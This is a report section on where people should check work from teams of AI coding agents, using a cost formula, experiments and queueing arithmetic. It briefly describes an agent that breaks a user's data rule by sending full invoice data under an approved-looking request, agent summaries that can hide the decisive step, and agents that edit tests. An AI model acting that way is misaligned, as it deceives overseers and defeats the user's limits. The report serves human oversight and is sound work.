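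## Where in the pipeline should people check the work?

People can't read everything that a team of agents produces, so they have to choose what to check. A simple formula estimates the value of a check, in hours:

value = p × d × L − c

Here p is the chance that the work contains an error at that point, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the later cost that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the review.

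Suppose, for illustration, that a specification has a 10 percent chance of misstating the user's request, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of such errors. Fixing an error takes one hour at this stage, or 20 hours once agents have built the wrong feature, so each catch saves 19 hours. On average, the check saves 0.10 × 0.60 × 19 = 1.14 hours before subtracting review time. If the review takes half an hour, the net saving is 0.64 hours.

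By comparison, if the finished code has a 20 percent chance of containing a fault, the reviewer has a 50 percent chance of catching it, and catching it saves eight hours, a two-hour review saves only 0.8 hours on average. The review would break even if each catch saved 20 hours, and catching a fault in payment or medical software can easily save more than that.

A second, identical check saves less time than the first. The first leaves 4 percent of specifications wrong, so the second saves at most 0.04 × 0.60 × 19 = 0.46 hours, slightly less than the time it takes, and it would probably miss the same errors again. The formula also leaves out the time agents spend waiting and the good work that reviewers spoil or send back.

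### Five places for a check

| Place | What the person must see | What they can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The original request, the specification and the agent's assumptions | Work on a misread request | Assumptions that nobody noticed; later coding errors |
| Division of work and interfaces | Who owns each part, which parts depend on each other, and who tests the whole | A split that separates connected rules or leaves a job without an owner | Dependencies that appear later |
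| Change to an agreed interface | The old and new versions, the reason, and every part that uses the interface | The change, before other agents build on it | New behavior behind an unchanged interface |
| Integration | Test results for the combined program, and any tests that agents changed | The merge or release | Untested cases; a working feature that nobody wanted |
| Irreversible action | The exact command, its effects, and whether a backup exists | That action | Harm from earlier steps that looked safe; faults in the code |

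A specification check has a large L because all the later work depends on the specification. It can also make later reviews easier. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that code takes much less effort to review if it started from the developer's own specification.

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a method that replaced human code review altogether in a change to 189 files of a 717,000-line program. The method repeatedly checks the written specification against the existing code until the checks find nothing more. An agent then writes the new code, and a final audit compares it with the specification. The project had no tests that could establish whether the result was correct, so the number of remaining errors is hard to know.

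Checking the division of work takes little time, since a person only has to read a list of parts, owners and connections. In the invoice task, someone who saw the contradictory instructions about rounding could have resolved them in a minute. In the sepsis experiment, the same check would have shown that nobody was assigned to test the complete program.

Interfaces can change too often for a person to approve every change. Software can notify the affected agents, as AECP does, so a person might see only the changes that alter behavior or affect several owners. At this stage, a person would learn of agent A's rule about saved prices only if A reported it.

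At integration, a reviewer can see how the changes work together. Reading agent A's and agent B's changes separately gives a low d for the stock price bug, because each looks correct. Running the combined program gives a much higher d, as long as the test reads a price before changing it. A reviewer with 20 minutes should probably spend them running a few tests like this instead of reading more code.

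Irreversible actions are rarely wrong, but when they are, they can do great damage. If a deletion has a 0.1 percent chance of being a mistake that would set a project back 2,000 hours, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of such mistakes, checking it saves an average of 1.6 hours. If the mistake would take only an hour to undo, the same check saves an average of about three seconds, which is less time than it takes to read the request.

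### Experiments on when to check

The formula favors early checks when errors become harder to undo. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person worked both with a single check at the end and with extra checks along the way. A model chose when the extra checks happened, to minimize the total time.

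The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. The tasks had clear right and wrong results, so the experiment does not show whether early checks help people notice subtle faults.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people do six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could step in during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

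| What the person could do | Average share of tasks done correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Step in during execution | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

Neither editing the plan nor stepping in during execution made a significant difference overall, but the effects depended on the task. Editing helped a little when the plan was flawed, raising success on one task from 0 to between 10 and 13 percent. On another task, where the plan was already good, editing lowered success from about 92 to about 79 percent. Stepping in during execution clearly helped on one task where the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Because editing can make a good plan worse, it may be safer for people to question or reject a plan than to rewrite it.

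In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied when an agent working on real software issues received advice. They resumed failed attempts from different points, each time with a plan from a stronger model rather than a person. A plan given shortly before the agent's first edit to the source code rescued 34.8 percent of 161 failures, compared with 26.7 percent for a plan given a fifth of the way through the original run and 31.1 percent for one given near the end. These differences were not statistically significant.

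The choice of adviser mattered more than the timing. On a larger set of 223 failures, plans from the stronger model rescued 35.4 percent, while plans from the agent's own model rescued 5.4 percent, barely more than the 4.0 percent that succeeded with no advice. In live runs, a single plan from the stronger model did about as well as repeated reviews, and the advice cost 11 to 15 percent as much. Just before the first edit may also be a good time for a human check, because the agent has investigated the problem but not yet changed the program.

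*Review Beats Planning* (2026) argues for a later check. It recommends that one model write the code and another then look for bugs, because advice on how to solve a problem can mislead the coding model. This recommendation applies to small, self-contained problems, where starting again takes little work.

The experiments with people used tasks other than software development, and the software studies had no human participants. None of these experiments tested the advice to check the division of work, interface changes and integration, which is inferred from how agent teams fail.

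### Approval, later review or escalation?

A team can require approval before an action, review the work afterward, or escalate to a person only when there is a warning sign.

Approval in advance suits irreversible actions best, but people need to see the consequences of what they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv` and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the agent is breaking the user's rule.

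The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this, using four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
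| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and each decision took about 17 seconds longer than with the short description, which would add about 85 minutes over 300 requests. Such a screen therefore makes sense for a few important actions but not for every command.

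A team can also make fewer actions irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which let people undo a mistake after reviewing it. Where approval is still necessary, software outside the agent should enforce it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose such a design so that the limits do not depend on the agent's compliance.

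People can review code on a separate branch after the agents have acted, because nobody uses that code yet. Reviewing at this point interrupts the agents less, but the reviewer may see only a short summary of a long run. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system that did the work may also have written the explanation and checked the result. The reviewer therefore needs the harness's own record of the commands, changes and test results.

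Escalation saves the most time if the warning signs are good. For example, the harness could call a person when an agent edits a test, asks for new permissions or repeatedly fails at the same step. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a related system for automated research in Codex. The system prompts the agent to look for ambiguities before carrying out a plan, and to check for departures from the plan before stopping. Some departures need the user's approval. The agent makes these assessments itself, so it may overlook its own misunderstandings.

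*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a condition for when a cheap first check saves money:

cost of the first check < (1 − share escalated) × cost of a full review

The paper applies this to reviews by a language model, but the arithmetic also works for people. If a full review takes 30 minutes and the first check escalates 20 percent of the work, the first check saves time as long as it takes less than 24 minutes. If it takes 2 minutes, the average review time falls from 30 minutes to 8.

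Faulty work that passes the first check never reaches the full review. If the first check flags 70 percent of errors and the reviewer catches 60 percent of those, together they catch only 42 percent of all errors. People should therefore also check some unflagged work.

### When agents submit faster than people can review

Even a good check fails if nobody has time for it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review with a standard formula for the average wait in a queue:

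W = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v²) / 2] × S

S is the average time per review, ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work requires, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by S. Suppose one reviewer works eight hours a day, reviews take half an hour on average, and v is 1. The reviewer can then finish 16 pull requests a day.

| Pull requests submitted per day | Share of reviewer's time needed | Average wait before review (working hours) |
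|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 14 | 88% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 94% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 125% | Grows without limit |

Going from 12 pull requests a day to 15 makes the wait five times as long. At 20 a day, the backlog grows by four every day, so after ten working days 40 pull requests are waiting, which is two and a half days of work for the reviewer.

In the model, an overloaded reviewer has good reason to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, because every minute of review delays everything else. Scrutiny therefore falls when there is the most work to check. The company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically.

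Risk tiers are a more deliberate way to save time. Suppose four of 20 daily pull requests are high-risk and get 45 minutes of review each, and six are medium-risk and get 30. The other ten go through automated checks, and the reviewer spends 30 minutes on one of them, chosen at random. Review then takes 6.5 hours a day instead of 10. Risk tiers work only if the team can tell which changes are risky.

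In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a simple rule based on features such as size and file type to predict which of 33,707 agent pull requests would need the most reviews and comments. The 20 percent with the highest predictions included 69 percent of those that actually needed the most. But a change that needs a lot of discussion is not necessarily dangerous. Some small changes that looked safe also needed a lot of review, and agent B's faulty addition to the stock price program is only two lines long.

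Reviewing a random sample of changes classified as low-risk can show whether the classification is accurate, but it stops few individual errors. If 2 percent of 1,000 low-risk changes are faulty and people review a random 100, about 18 of the 20 faulty changes will go unreviewed. The sample also has a 12 percent chance of containing no faulty changes.

The remaining option is to slow the agents down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the system should delay or pause some agents, or the organization should add reviewers. In the example, limiting the agents to 14 pull requests a day would keep the average wait at 3.5 hours. The agents would submit six fewer pull requests a day, but only two fewer would be reviewed,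 because the reviewer can finish at most 16.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The value of any check depends on d, which few teams know. Reid and colleagues propose measuring it by planting known errors, either invented or based on earlier near misses, in the work that reviewers receive. The right answer may be unclear in cases from past work, so experts first judge those cases with plenty of time. The organization then compares their judgments with what reviewers catch under a normal workload to see which kinds of error people miss when they are busy.

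If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted specification errors, their estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 45 to 74 percent. In the example at the start of this section, the check would then be worth between 0.85 and 1.4 hours. The check takes half an hour, so even this small test would justify it.

The report recommends these tests but gives no results from them. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the system must still keep it out of the product.

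For a team of agents, some planted errors should involve more than one change. A test could give a reviewer the work of agents A and B on the stock price program, each with passing tests, and record whether the reviewer runs the combined program. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished run and identify where someone could have stopped it. This would test whether they understand how the agents' work fits together.

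### What can a reviewing agent take over?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human code reviewers. It claims that agents can already meet every goal of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost. It also argues that mandatory human review slows delivery while creating an appearance of assurance. The evidence on how often people approve without looking closely supports this last point.

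But agents also miss a lot. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that other agents had made to Django. All the changes passed the original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mainly because they failed stricter tests. The models could run code and write their own tests. Each worked at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

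| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Average cost per review, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

The acceptance rates may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked something the original request did not require. The sample also left out faults that ordinary tests would catch.

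A review that costs a few cents is still worth having. About one in six agent-written Django changes that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. If a reviewing agent accepts 45 percent of the wrong changes and rejects 9 percent of the right ones (the averages across all settings), about 9 percent of the changes it accepts will be wrong. That is too many for an agent's approval to be the only check on important code.

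A second model may help, though *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) finds that the benefit depends on which model writes and which one reviews. Agents can also review plans. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), the main agent is not allowed to write code until a reviewer and a critic have agreed to its plan. The agents then repeat the process for the code.

*VALG* (2026), which describes agents for machine learning theory research, offers a sensible rule for dividing the work. People make open-ended choices, such as which problem to pursue, while agents check work against fixed criteria. In software, agents could compare code with an interface contract, run the combined tests and look for changes missing from the pull-request description. This rule has not been tested against other ways of dividing reviews, and it works only if the criteria are right.

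*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly would have people resolve ambiguous requirements, decide which consequences are acceptable, approve releases and judge how the software performs in use. Agents would do routine sorting, analyze logs and make the first review. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people even when an agent could make them, so that people get enough practice to do their part well.
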